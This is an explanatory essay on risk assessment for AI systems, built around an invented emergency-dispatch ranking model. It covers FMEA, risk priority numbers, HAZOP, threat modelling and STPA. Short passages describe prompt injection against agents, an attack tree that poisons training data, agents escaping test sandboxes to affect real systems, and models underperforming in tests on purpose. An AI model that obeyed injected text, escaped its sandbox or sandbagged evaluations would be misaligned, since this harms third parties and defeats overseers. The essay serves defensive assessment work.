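# Risk assessment for AI systems: failure modes, redundancy and the hazards nobody listed

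## What a risk assessment does and the terms it uses

A risk assessment is a structured study of what can go wrong with a system. Assessors list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, look at the precautions, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The practice is well established in nuclear power and aviation, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, credit it with part of those industries' gains in safety. The practice is still new in AI, where it applies to systems with one public-safety job, such as sorting emergency calls. It also applies to general-purpose models, which can attempt almost any task a user types in, and to agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions through software tools.

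Risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### An invented emergency service

An imaginary emergency service, whose figures are all invented, receives 100,000 calls a year, and 2,000 of them are life-threatening. Software turns each call into text, and an AI model ranks the text by urgency. The model ranks 2% of the life-threatening calls too low, or 40 a year, about one every nine days. An automated second check then reviews each ranking before a human dispatcher decides which call gets the next ambulance.

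Forty calls in 100,000 is 0.04%, so the supplier could truthfully advertise a figure of 99.96%, but the relevant failure rate for someone whose heart has stopped is one in fifty.

An assessment of this service would go through six steps, probably more than once:

1. Set the boundary. The assessors decide what belongs to the system, who uses it and under what conditions.
2. Find the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to harm.
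3. Estimate the risk: how often each chain of events happens and how bad the outcome is.
4. Add safeguards, and check that they haven't made something else worse. If the second check moves every doubtful call to the top of the queue, the callers who rightly stood at the top now wait longer.
5. Judge what remains against a limit on acceptable risk. Developers may set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
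6. Watch the system in use, and revise the assessment when the callers, the software or the staff change.

The first five steps roughly follow the procedure in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. Assessors first identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones. They then identify the intended use and any misuse they can predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as calling an emergency number about a lost cat.

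ISO/IEC also rank safeguards by preference. The first choice is a design that removes or reduces the hazard, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Guards and protective devices come second, and information for the user comes last. By that ranking, a leaflet reminding dispatchers about the 2% is the weakest measure, and the emergency service should first ask whether a call with the words "not breathing" needs to pass through the AI at all.

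### Hazards, failures and safeguards

Several of the words in those steps have everyday meanings that overlap. In an assessment they need to stay apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the emergency service |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A patient dies because the ambulance came late |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions | A life-threatening call sits behind less urgent ones |
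| Failure mode | A particular way in which a part stops doing what it should | The speech-to-text software drops words when a caller whispers |
| Scenario | A chain of events that leads from a first cause to a harm | A caller whispers, the text loses the key words, the model ranks the call low, nobody corrects it, and the ambulance comes late |
| Safeguard | Anything that prevents a scenario, detects it or limits its harm | The second check; the dispatcher |
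| Redundancy | More than one means of doing the same safety task, so that one may fail | The second check and the dispatcher can each catch a call with too low a rank |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place | Harm from those of the 40 calls that get past both |

Redundancy helps only to the extent that a single cause doesn't defeat both safeguards at once. Engineers call the failure of both from one cause a common-cause failure.

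The sources differ most on the term "hazard". ISO/IEC use it for any potential source of harm. The narrower meaning in the table comes from Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of finding hazards in complex systems. They narrow the term for practical reasons, to focus on what engineers can control. Whether a release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town. The plant's engineers can't do much about either, but they can do something about the release. Similarly, an emergency service doesn't choose how ill its callers are or how bad the traffic is, but it does control the order of its queue. A badly ordered queue may hurt nobody on a quiet night with five idle ambulances, but it is still a hazard because it will hurt someone on a busy night.

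Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes in listing hazards. The first is to list a broken part as the hazard ("brake failure"), which narrows the search too early because the same dangerous state may have other causes. "The AI makes an error" is a mistake of this kind. The second is to list a condition that the system needs in order to work. For example, an aircraft in flight could crash, but flight doesn't belong on the list because an aircraft has to fly to do its job. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

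### Risk as three questions

The word "risk" has been even harder to define. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define it. After four years the committee gave up and advised authors to define it for themselves.

Kaplan already had a definition, which Touzet and colleagues have since applied to AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, started from what people want to know when they ask about a risk. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One set of answers is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of triplets,

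R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where N is the number of scenarios. For the emergency service one triplet might be: a whispering caller's text loses its key words and the call gets a low rank; this happens twice a year; the ambulance comes ten minutes late. Those numbers are invented too. Kaplan advised assessors to write down the scenario in which everything goes to plan before any of the others. It sounds like a formality, but it is hard to list departures from a plan that nobody has written out.

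Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, because they thought the common definition, probability times consequence, was misleading. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a fault in the speech-to-text software delays four life-threatening calls a year, at scattered times. Suppose also that once in ten years a bad software update delays nearly every life-threatening call for a week, about 40 of them. Both risks average four delayed calls a year, which hides the fact that better software might fix the first, while the second is a disaster that calls for a way to switch back to the old version within minutes. Multiplication is still used in practice. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses an index that multiplies probability by severity to record the risk of each hazard. This seems fine for sorting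 a long list, so long as the triplets stay on file.

Kaplan and Garrick point out in their 1981 paper that risk depends on what the person judging it knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a developer who has seen a model's internal test results and a hospital that has seen the sales material may judge the same product's risk differently without either making a logical error. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road runs less risk from it.

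Safeguards can reduce a risk but never eliminate it. Crossing the ocean in a liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat, but it still carries a little risk. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk.

If a company publishes only test scores for its model, it does not fully answer the three questions. A high score on a test of hacking skill is evidence about what the model can do, but not about who would use the skill, against which target, how often or with what damage. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model and say that developers' published estimates mostly cover only these inputs.

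### Accidents and adversaries

The causes discussed so far have been accidents, but harm can also come from an adversary who looks for a system's weak point and attacks it. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) call protection against unintended harm *safety* and protection against deliberate attack *security*. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise alters a letter, the receiver's own calculation no longer matches the checksum, which reveals the damage. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to stop them.

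How likely a failure is depends on whether it happens by accident or someone causes it deliberately. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the route to it. Suppose an odd phrase sends any call containing it to the bottom of the queue. If callers happen to say it once in a million calls, the invented service meets it about once in ten years. But someone who knows the phrase and can get it into the text of a call can trigger the failure at any time. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to accidents, but Qi and colleagues explain that security specialists prefer to consider the worst case for attacks, partly because attackers keep changing their methods.

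Ordinary users sometimes give a system strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and Qi and colleagues treat these cases as a grey area. A man with a sprained ankle who reports chest pain because he has heard it brings an ambulance faster probably belongs there too.

Not everyone separates safety from security by intent. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. The two tests disagree about a swindler who gets a chatbot to write fraudulent letters. The hostile intent suggests a security problem, but the harm runs from the system to the world, which suggests a safety problem. The label matters less than whether the assessment covers the case. Qi and colleagues worry that researchers use "AI safety" to include attacks without saying so, while lawmakers take the phrase in its older sense and write rules only for accidents.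 An assessor needs to consider both safety and security because a break-in can lead to an accident, as when an attacker takes over a car's controls and the car crashes.

### The model, the system and the conditions of use

A risk assessment starts by setting a boundary, and with AI it is easy to draw it too tightly, around the model alone. Casper and Mindermann define an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, often after learning from data. An AI system is one or more models plus the other components, such as user interfaces and content filters, that make up a usable application. In the emergency service, the model is the program that produces the ranking. The system also includes the speech-to-text software, the second check, the screen and the rule for ordering the queue. It makes sense to include the dispatcher too, since Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the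 boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, and the service decides how dispatchers work. Test results depend on the whole system. The same model may perform quite differently with different tools or memory, so Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to document the configuration they tested.

The boundary has to cover conditions too. Developers of automated cars write down an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which people may use the system. Good results on a highway in clear weather don't justify sending the car through a city in snow. Khlaaf proposed applying the idea to AI in general, with a description that covers the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces, the groups at particular risk of harm and the assets that need protection. For the emergency service, the domain might be calls in English or Spanish, on an audible line, at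 no more than 40 an hour. The average is about 11, and the limit, like the rest of the example, is invented. If a storm brings 200 calls in an hour, the service is outside its domain, which raises the questions of who would notice and what the dispatchers would do then.

A general-purpose model has no natural domain of this kind. The same model may draft a love letter, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a water company. Khlaaf argues that assessing its risk in general is intractable because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Aviation offers a precedent, since authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

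That works well for a hospital that has one use in mind. It is less help to the model's developer, who has to make the release decision before most of the uses exist, and it does little about criminals, who ignore stated conditions of use. With agents, an operator can at least enforce part of the boundary by giving the agent access only to the tools and files its task requires. Casper and Mindermann put this practice, known as least privilege, first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

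A trained model also differs from designed machinery in ways that affect every later step of the assessment. An engineer assessing a pump has a parts list, knows what each part is for and can look up how often such parts have failed. A trained model has no such list, because its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to data. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown", with no full blueprint of their internal logic. As Khlaaf puts it, the designers choose how the model learns, but this doesn't determine what it learns. The model's inputs are also open-ended. A pump handles water within a range of pressures, while callers in distress can say anything, in any order. And the behaviour changes with each version, so fixing one weakness may create another. The 2% in the emergency service therefore applies to one version of one model,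 on one year's calls. The next version might also miss 40 life-threatening calls a year, but of a kind that the second check and the dispatchers have never had to catch.

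## Listing failure modes and threats part by part

Once assessors have drawn the boundary of a system, the most direct way to find out what can go wrong is to go through it part by part. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which began in the US military in the 1940s, does this with a table. For each part, the assessors list the ways it could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and any existing means of detecting it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which applies safety strategies from other industries to language models, describes FMEA as bottom-up because it starts with a failed component and works up to the effect on the whole system.

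Here are four rows for the emergency service, with invented details.

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text software | Turns "can't breathe" into "can't leave" for callers with one regional accent | The training recordings included few such speakers | The model ranks the call low and the ambulance comes late | The dispatcher, if he plays the recording instead of reading the text |
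| Link from the phone network to the queue | Drops the caller's location | The phone company changed its data format | The call gets the right rank, but the crew has no address | An empty field on the dispatcher's screen |
| Ranking model | A new version ranks falls lower than the old one did | The supplier retrained the model on different data | People with broken wrists wait longer | A weekly report on waiting times |
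| Ranking model | Gives the top rank to a minor case | A caller recites symptoms he doesn't have | A sicker caller waits | The ambulance crew, on arrival |

The lost location is a failure of a connection, and assessors could easily miss it if they listed only the boxes on the supplier's diagram. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example in which no single component seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Their proposed version of FMEA for AI lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls, which at least gives assessors a list to start from. They don't report testing whether assessors who use it find more failure modes.

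The model update is also a known problem, which *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists as "version drift" among fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models. In the emergency service, the shift would show up in the weekly report only after people had already waited. It would be better to replay a fixed set of old calls with known correct ranks before the new version goes live. Pan and colleagues include errors on such "sentinel cases" among the warning signs of drift. The row also needs splitting, because each row gets only one severity score, and a version that ranked chest pain lower would do much more harm than one that ranked falls lower.

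### The risk priority number

A full table may run to hundreds of rows, so assessors need a way to decide which to deal with first. Traditionally they score each row from 1 to 10 on severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score is bad news: it means that the failure would probably go unnoticed. They then multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN), which can run from 1 to 1,000:

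RPN = S × O × D

With invented scores, the four rows come out in this order:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-transcribed accent | 9 | 5 | 6 | 270 |
| Caller manipulates the ranking | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Update ranks falls lower | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Lost location | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

By this ranking, the service should deal with the broken wrists before the lost locations, even though a caller who passes out before giving an address may die with an ambulance two streets away. The lost location is rare and easy to spot. Those are good reasons to worry about it less, but the multiplication determines how much less, using a trade-off that nobody chose.

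The scores are also *ordinal*, which means they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses FMEA to study checks on radiation treatment, describes its own framework as only semi-quantitative for this reason. A scale designed for one use can also be unsuitable for another. On the medical scale in that report, the lowest occurrence score means a frequency of 0.01%. If the emergency service used that scale, a failure that affected ten callers a year would get the lowest score.

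The car industry has since dropped the risk priority number (RPN). In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car makers' association (VDA) merged their separate manuals into a single FMEA handbook (AIAG, 2019). AIAG and VDA (2019) explained in their slides that the RPN weights the three factors equally and gives the same score to every combination that multiplies to 80. There are 21 of these, including a failure with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 2, and a trivial nuisance that happens all the time and hardly anyone notices, with severity 1, occurrence 10 and detection 8.

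The handbook replaces the RPN with *action priority*. Assessors look up the three scores in a table to find a priority of high, medium or low. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's help page, the table emphasizes severity first, then occurrence, then detection. When a row is rated high, the team must propose a better safeguard or record why the existing ones are good enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced the method.

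Action priority is an improvement, but a severity of 10 doesn't guarantee a high priority, because the table also takes the other two scores into account. Nor can the table correct scores that were guesses. Whichever method assessors use, it seems wise to read every row with a severity of 9 or 10 individually.

### Trials on language models

Six medical physicists at Ohio State University tried FMEA on a language model that would advise their group on departmental policies and professional guidelines. Faught, Klages and colleagues report in *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology* that each physicist listed failure modes alone, and all six then scored the combined list independently. Only one physicist had thought of each of half the 22 failure modes on that list. The only one that all six had listed was the model's limited ability to handle policy updates. A single assessor would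 therefore have missed many of these failure modes, and all six may have missed others.

The physicists also had a language model list ten failure modes and score them. Six matched theirs. The human and machine RPNs for those six differed by as much as 144 points, but each pair fell on the same side of 125, the level at which a guide for medical physicists suggests paying more attention. Nine of the model's ten failure modes scored above 125. The other had a severity of 10, the highest possible, so anyone who read only the rows above 125 would have missed it.

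Language models are also good at adding failure modes to the list. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, researchers used them to look for further failures in an automated radiotherapy planning tool that other teams had already analysed. The models produced 79 failure modes that the earlier analyses lacked. Only three had a risk priority number above 125, so most of the additions were low priorities, though somebody still had to read them. All three concerned confusion over who was responsible for what, which is easy to leave out of a list of software parts.

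Analyses of this kind are still uncommon. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of research on summaries of medical records, found that only six of the studies (20%) included a failure analysis. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) developed one for such summaries in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. Eight experts drew up 14 failure modes and replaced the ten-point scales with five-point ones. Reviewers then looked for these failures in 36 discharge summaries that an open model had written from real records at Geneva University Hospitals.

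Agreement among the reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching moderate to substantial levels on which failures were present and good levels on severity and detectability. This suggests that different people can apply the list and get similar results, which is important because the scores depend on judgment. But the 36 summaries came from only four patients, and agreement among reviewers doesn't show that the list includes every harmful failure.

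Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used part of FMEA differently, to sort alarms from a system already running. They ran an AI agent for financial audits 220 times on 120 bundles of synthetic documents. Automatic monitors raised 10,453 findings. The researchers sorted these by severity, sent 243 "critical" ones to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

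This cuts the reading by a factor of 43, but 220 of the 243 findings came from hidden files that the simulator had added by mistake. The severities also match labels the researchers had given the monitors beforehand, so the sorting is only as good as those labels. The monitors did not distinguish runs with a planted error from clean ones, because the agent was treating every document as an invoice, and this larger fault masked the planted one. The researchers left probability out of the sorting because they had no record of real use to estimate it from.

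### Guide words

FMEA starts from a part that fails, whereas a group doing a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from what the system should be doing and imagines departures from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how the group applies fixed *guide words*, such as "no", "more" and "less", to a parameter of the system and looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

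For example, the designers might have intended about 5% of emergency calls to get the top rank, which would cover the 2% that are life-threatening and leave some margin for doubt.

- "No": for an hour, no call gets the top rank. Perhaps the model has crashed and the queue software is giving every call a middle rank by default.
- "Less": the share falls to 1%. At least half of the life-threatening calls must then be somewhere lower in the queue.
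- "More": during a storm, the share rises to 30%. Each ranking may be defensible, since people under fallen trees do need help quickly, but the dispatcher now has nearly a third of the queue tied for first place and must sort it by hand.

An assessor who worked only from a list of broken parts could easily miss the storm, because nothing has broken. STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is designed for hazards of this kind. The guide words, though they seem almost childish, make the group discuss cases that nobody would have raised unprompted. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a looser version, the structured what-if technique, in which the prompts include timing and amount. For example, the group might ask what happens if the rank reaches the screen after the dispatcher has already sent the last ambulance.

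### Thinking like an attacker

The caller who invents symptoms fits awkwardly into the FMEA table, because the model hasn't broken down and he is getting the result he wants. Security specialists start from people like him in *threat modelling*, where they list what is worth protecting (the assets), who might want to attack it (the adversaries) and where an attack could begin (the entry points).

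Khlaaf notes that information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. These make a convenient checklist for identifying the assets. The emergency service has to keep callers' addresses confidential, the queue in order and the lines open. The adversaries might include an impatient caller, a violent man looking for his former partner's new address, and a gang that blocks the lines and demands a ransom. Each would probably use a different entry point. The caller needs only a phone, while the man might bribe a dispatcher and the gang might break in through the supplier's update system.

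An *attack tree* breaks one adversary's goal into the steps that would achieve it. Engineers draw fault trees for accidents in much the same way. Suppose the goal is to get a minor case to the top of the queue. Any one of these routes would do, but each route needs both of its steps:

- Lie to the model
  - Find out which words get the highest rank
  - Say them on a call
- Change the rank afterwards
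  - Steal a dispatcher's password
  - Reach the queue software from outside the control room
- Corrupt the next version of the model
  - Get false records into the supplier's training data
  - Get enough of them past the supplier's checks

The tree shows that better passwords do nothing to block the easiest route, which is to phone someone and lie. Assessors can find further branches in ATLAS, in which the US non-profit MITRE catalogues attack tactics against AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues recommend such catalogues for identifying the actors, assets and conditions that may lead to harm.

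Agents add many entry points, because an agent that reads web pages and email may treat any sentence in them as an instruction. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can therefore try to steer it. Pan and colleagues include such hidden instructions among their 12 failure modes. Their suggested controls include a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, and a requirement to record where each piece of information came from.

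### When the adversary chooses the input

The manipulated ranking scored 2 for occurrence, which gave it an RPN of 128. The occurrence score was low because few people knew how to manipulate the ranking. If someone posts a video of the exact words that bring an ambulance fastest, that score might rise to 9 within a week and the RPN to 576, without any change to the system.

The first score was too low because, as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker can trigger some rare failures at will. But raising the score doesn't solve the problem, because if the service blocks the phrase, people who want to jump the queue will look for another. The occurrence score in one row therefore depends on the safeguards in the others. The detection score has the same weakness, since liars can adapt to any check they know about.

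Instead of rating the occurrence of a deliberate attack, assessors can describe the knowledge, access, money and time it requires and compare these with what each adversary has. This ranks attacks roughly by ease but doesn't give their probability. Khlaaf warns that security scoring schemes also produce subjective scores, and that they rate individual weaknesses rather than model threats to the design as a whole. She would use threat modelling within a wider safety assessment, because security specialists may never consider what harm a system does when nobody attacks it.

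### How well the methods fit AI

Khlaaf was also an early critic of using FMEA for AI. In 2023 she argued that researchers who borrowed it had overlooked its origins in hardware. Hardware parts fail at random, for example through wear or radiation. Engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails. Software failures are *systematic*, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes the design. She thought this problem was worse in learned models, because they are so large and their behaviour is so hard to predict. FMEA also doesn't cover behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole, since it concerns defects in components.

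The mis-transcribed accent shows why it matters whether a fault is random. Suppose callers with this accent make 1% of the calls and the software garbles half of those. That is 500 calls a year, or 0.5% of the total, and about ten of them are life-threatening if these callers are as ill as everyone else. The fault affects the same people repeatedly, and ringing back may not help them at all. A random fault would be spread over all callers, and anyone who rang back would almost certainly be understood the second time. A single occurrence score for all calls doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of fault.

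Her criticism seems right about the scores but less damaging to the list. The Ohio State physicists noticed without any failure rates that their adviser would handle policy updates badly, which is clearly a systematic failure. Khlaaf herself recommended basing AI assessments on a US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E. Boston and colleagues later took their severity classes from the same standard but left out probability.

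The objection about emergent behaviour is harder to answer. Pan and colleagues discuss security tests in which AI agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems. They trace such an incident through four levels: the agent finds an open network route, it continues past the edge of the sandbox, its actions have unauthorised effects, and the people running the test supervise it poorly. An assessor could give each of these a row in an FMEA table and still not see that together they amount to a break-in at another company.

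Ziosi and colleagues, writing three years after Khlaaf, put the general problem more mildly. They write that the complexity, generality and non-linear interactions of the most advanced models can "strain" methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems. (In a non-linear interaction, a small change can have a disproportionately large effect.) They treat how to find such interactions and unknown risks as an open question, and they deliberately offer no solution. They report one proposed adaptation, in which assessors start from a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its access allows it to do, then work towards possible harms.

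That seems a sensible response to the lack of a parts list for a trained model. In the emergency service, FMEA works well for the transcription software, the location link and the update procedure, but most of the ranking model's possible failures end up in one row that amounts to "gives the wrong rank". The column for existing detection is also hard to fill in. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for advanced AI are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. An assessor can write "content filter" in that column, but would struggle to justify scoring it 3 rather than 7.

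Good practice is to record the scope, assumptions, methods and every change between versions in the *risk register*, the document that holds the finished list of risks. If the supplier retrains the model every few months, the version history may be the most useful part.

The companies that develop the most advanced models mostly look for risks in the model itself rather than going through the whole system part by part. Ziosi and colleagues find that these companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as helping with weapons or AI research, and on its tendencies, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks deal less systematically with the access and tools a model gets and the setting in which people use it.

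OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and governments. From this OpenAI derives four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It then develops scenarios and threat models for these risks and tests its AI models against them. The section on identifying risks doesn't mention FMEA, HAZOP or any other named hazard analysis technique, so an outsider can't tell how systematic the search was.

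This approach makes some sense for a developer that can't foresee every use of its model and is worried mainly about disasters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An emergency service that builds on such a model still has to make its own list, because none of the four categories would cover 500 calls a year that are garbled because of the caller's accent, about ten of them for life-threatening emergencies.

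## Finding hazards that arise when no part fails

FMEA is a poor way to look for accidents in which every part does its job. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that hundreds of accidents have happened this way, largely because software has made systems so complex. One case in Leveson and Thomas's handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software responded to the signal as required, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

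A less expensive incident occurred on the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. When the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

The lander's software had the wrong requirements, and whether that counts as a failure is partly a question of definition. An FMEA team could certainly have listed "shuts the engines down too early" in its table. But the team would probably have looked for the cause among software bugs and broken sensors, and the lander had neither.

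Leveson and Thomas say that part-by-part analysis works when parts behave the same way together as they do alone. They think this was close enough to true for older electrical and mechanical equipment. It is less true of the emergency service. A dispatcher who has watched the model rank calls correctly for six months may read each call's text less carefully than he did in his first week, so testing him without the model could overstate how carefully he reads when he uses it.

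Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. On her account, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. In her method, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), analysts first name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why each might happen.

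### Losses and hazards

A *loss* is anything the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. It can be broader than injury or damage, and might include a leak of private information or the failure of a mission. The emergency service might start with two losses and three hazards, all invented, with the losses that each hazard could lead to in brackets:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
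- L-2: A caller's private information leaks.
- H-1: A life-threatening call waits behind less urgent ones (L-1).
- H-2: A crew sets out without a usable location (L-1).
- H-3: Someone without permission can read callers' addresses (L-2).

Analysts then invert each hazard to get a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet. For H-1, a life-threatening call must not wait behind less urgent ones. A second constraint is that if such a call does wait, someone or something must notice and move it up in time. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this point, because a team that writes down "install a second automated check" may never consider anything better.

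This stage is fairly easy for an ambulance service, because almost everyone agrees that late ambulances are bad. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that engineers have mostly used STPA where people agree on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash. The harms from AI systems are often disputed, so a team may have to settle a disagreement about values before it can list any hazards.

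### Who controls what

The diagram in the second stage, called a *control structure*, shows the controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they get. Controllers may be people, programs or organisations. Each has a *process model*, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. The dispatcher's process model includes his belief about which ambulances are free. If that belief is wrong, he can make a sensible decision that turns out badly.

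In table form, an invented control structure for the emergency service might be:

| Controller | Control actions | Acts on | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set staffing and the rules of the queue | Dispatchers and software | A weekly report on waiting times |
| Ranking model | Assign priority | The queue | The text of each new call |
| Second check | Confirm or change the priority | The queue | The same text, and the priority |
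| Dispatcher | Send or divert an ambulance | The crews | The queue on his screen; radio messages from crews |
| Crew | Treat the patient or drive to hospital | The patient | The patient's condition |

The last column reveals a gap in feedback. A crew knows within a minute of arriving how ill the patient is, but the table shows no way for that information to reach the managers or whoever maintains the ranking model. The model could rank the same kind of call too low for a year without anyone connecting the cases.

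Gaps of this kind seem to be common. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. In one real Google system, the team noticed that a controller lacked the information for its decisions after drawing a diagram with only four boxes, compared with 10 to 15 in a typical diagram there.

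Leveson and Thomas give a physical example from the University of Graz. The rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't show this, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Changing the software so that pilots could see they had stopped was a better solution than buying stronger pedals.

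### Unsafe ways to assign a priority

In the third stage, analysts take each control action and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four standard forms of *unsafe control action*. For "assign priority", each of these invented examples leads to H-1:

| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The model assigns no priority to a life-threatening call while other calls are waiting |
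| Provided, and causes a hazard | The model gives a sprained ankle the top priority when only one ambulance is free and a life-threatening call is waiting |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The model assigns a priority after the caller's first sentence, before she mentions that her husband has chest pain |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A priority stays in force after the patient has become much worse |

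The context is essential because giving a sprained ankle top priority does no harm while ambulances are idle. At this stage, analysts set aside causes and existing safeguards and turn each entry into a requirement, such as "a priority must not stay in force after the patient's condition has changed".

A priority stays in effect until something replaces it, so the last form applies here, though it is easy to skip because assigning a priority seems instantaneous. An analyst could also describe the same problem under the first form, as a failure to assign a *new* priority. It doesn't much matter which row the problem goes in, as long as it is recorded in one of them.

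### A correct priority that went out of date

The final stage is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The analyst considers four possibilities: the controller makes a bad decision despite having good information; its information is wrong, late or missing; the action never reaches what it is supposed to control; or the action arrives but doesn't have the expected effect.

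In this invented scenario, the information is out of date. At 14:02 a woman calls because her father has fallen and hurt his hip. He is awake and talking, and the model correctly gives the call a middle priority. At 14:09 she calls again to say that he has stopped responding. The queue software matches her number and attaches the second call to the existing record. It is designed to do this so that the service doesn't send forty ambulances when forty people call about one car crash.

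The model ranks each new record and the second check reviews each new ranking, but there is no new record, so neither does anything. At 14:11 an ambulance becomes free, and the dispatcher, following the queue, sends it to a man with a deep cut in his hand.

No part failed here. The transcription was accurate, the software correctly linked two calls about the same patient, and the priority was right when the model assigned it. The case doesn't count among the 40 life-threatening calls a year that the model ranks too low, because the model never ranked the second call. An FMEA row for the queue software would probably cover the opposite problem, joining two unrelated calls.

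One remedy is to rank the record again whenever new text arrives, but the order of the queue will then change while the dispatcher is reading it. Reranking also misses patients who get worse if nobody calls back to report it. For them, the service might show on the screen how long ago each priority was set and have someone phone any caller who has waited more than ten minutes.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a similar problem at Google in 2021. The company limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit for any service that seems to need less. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a limit far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks to give people time to object, but nobody received a message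 about it, and the cut caused a significant outage.

This is only a partial example of an accident with no failure, because the usage figure was wrong. But the program that made the cut worked as its designers intended, and so did the delay. According to the article, engineers had put a lot of effort into calculating the new limit but understood much less about the figures that went into it.

### Google's experience

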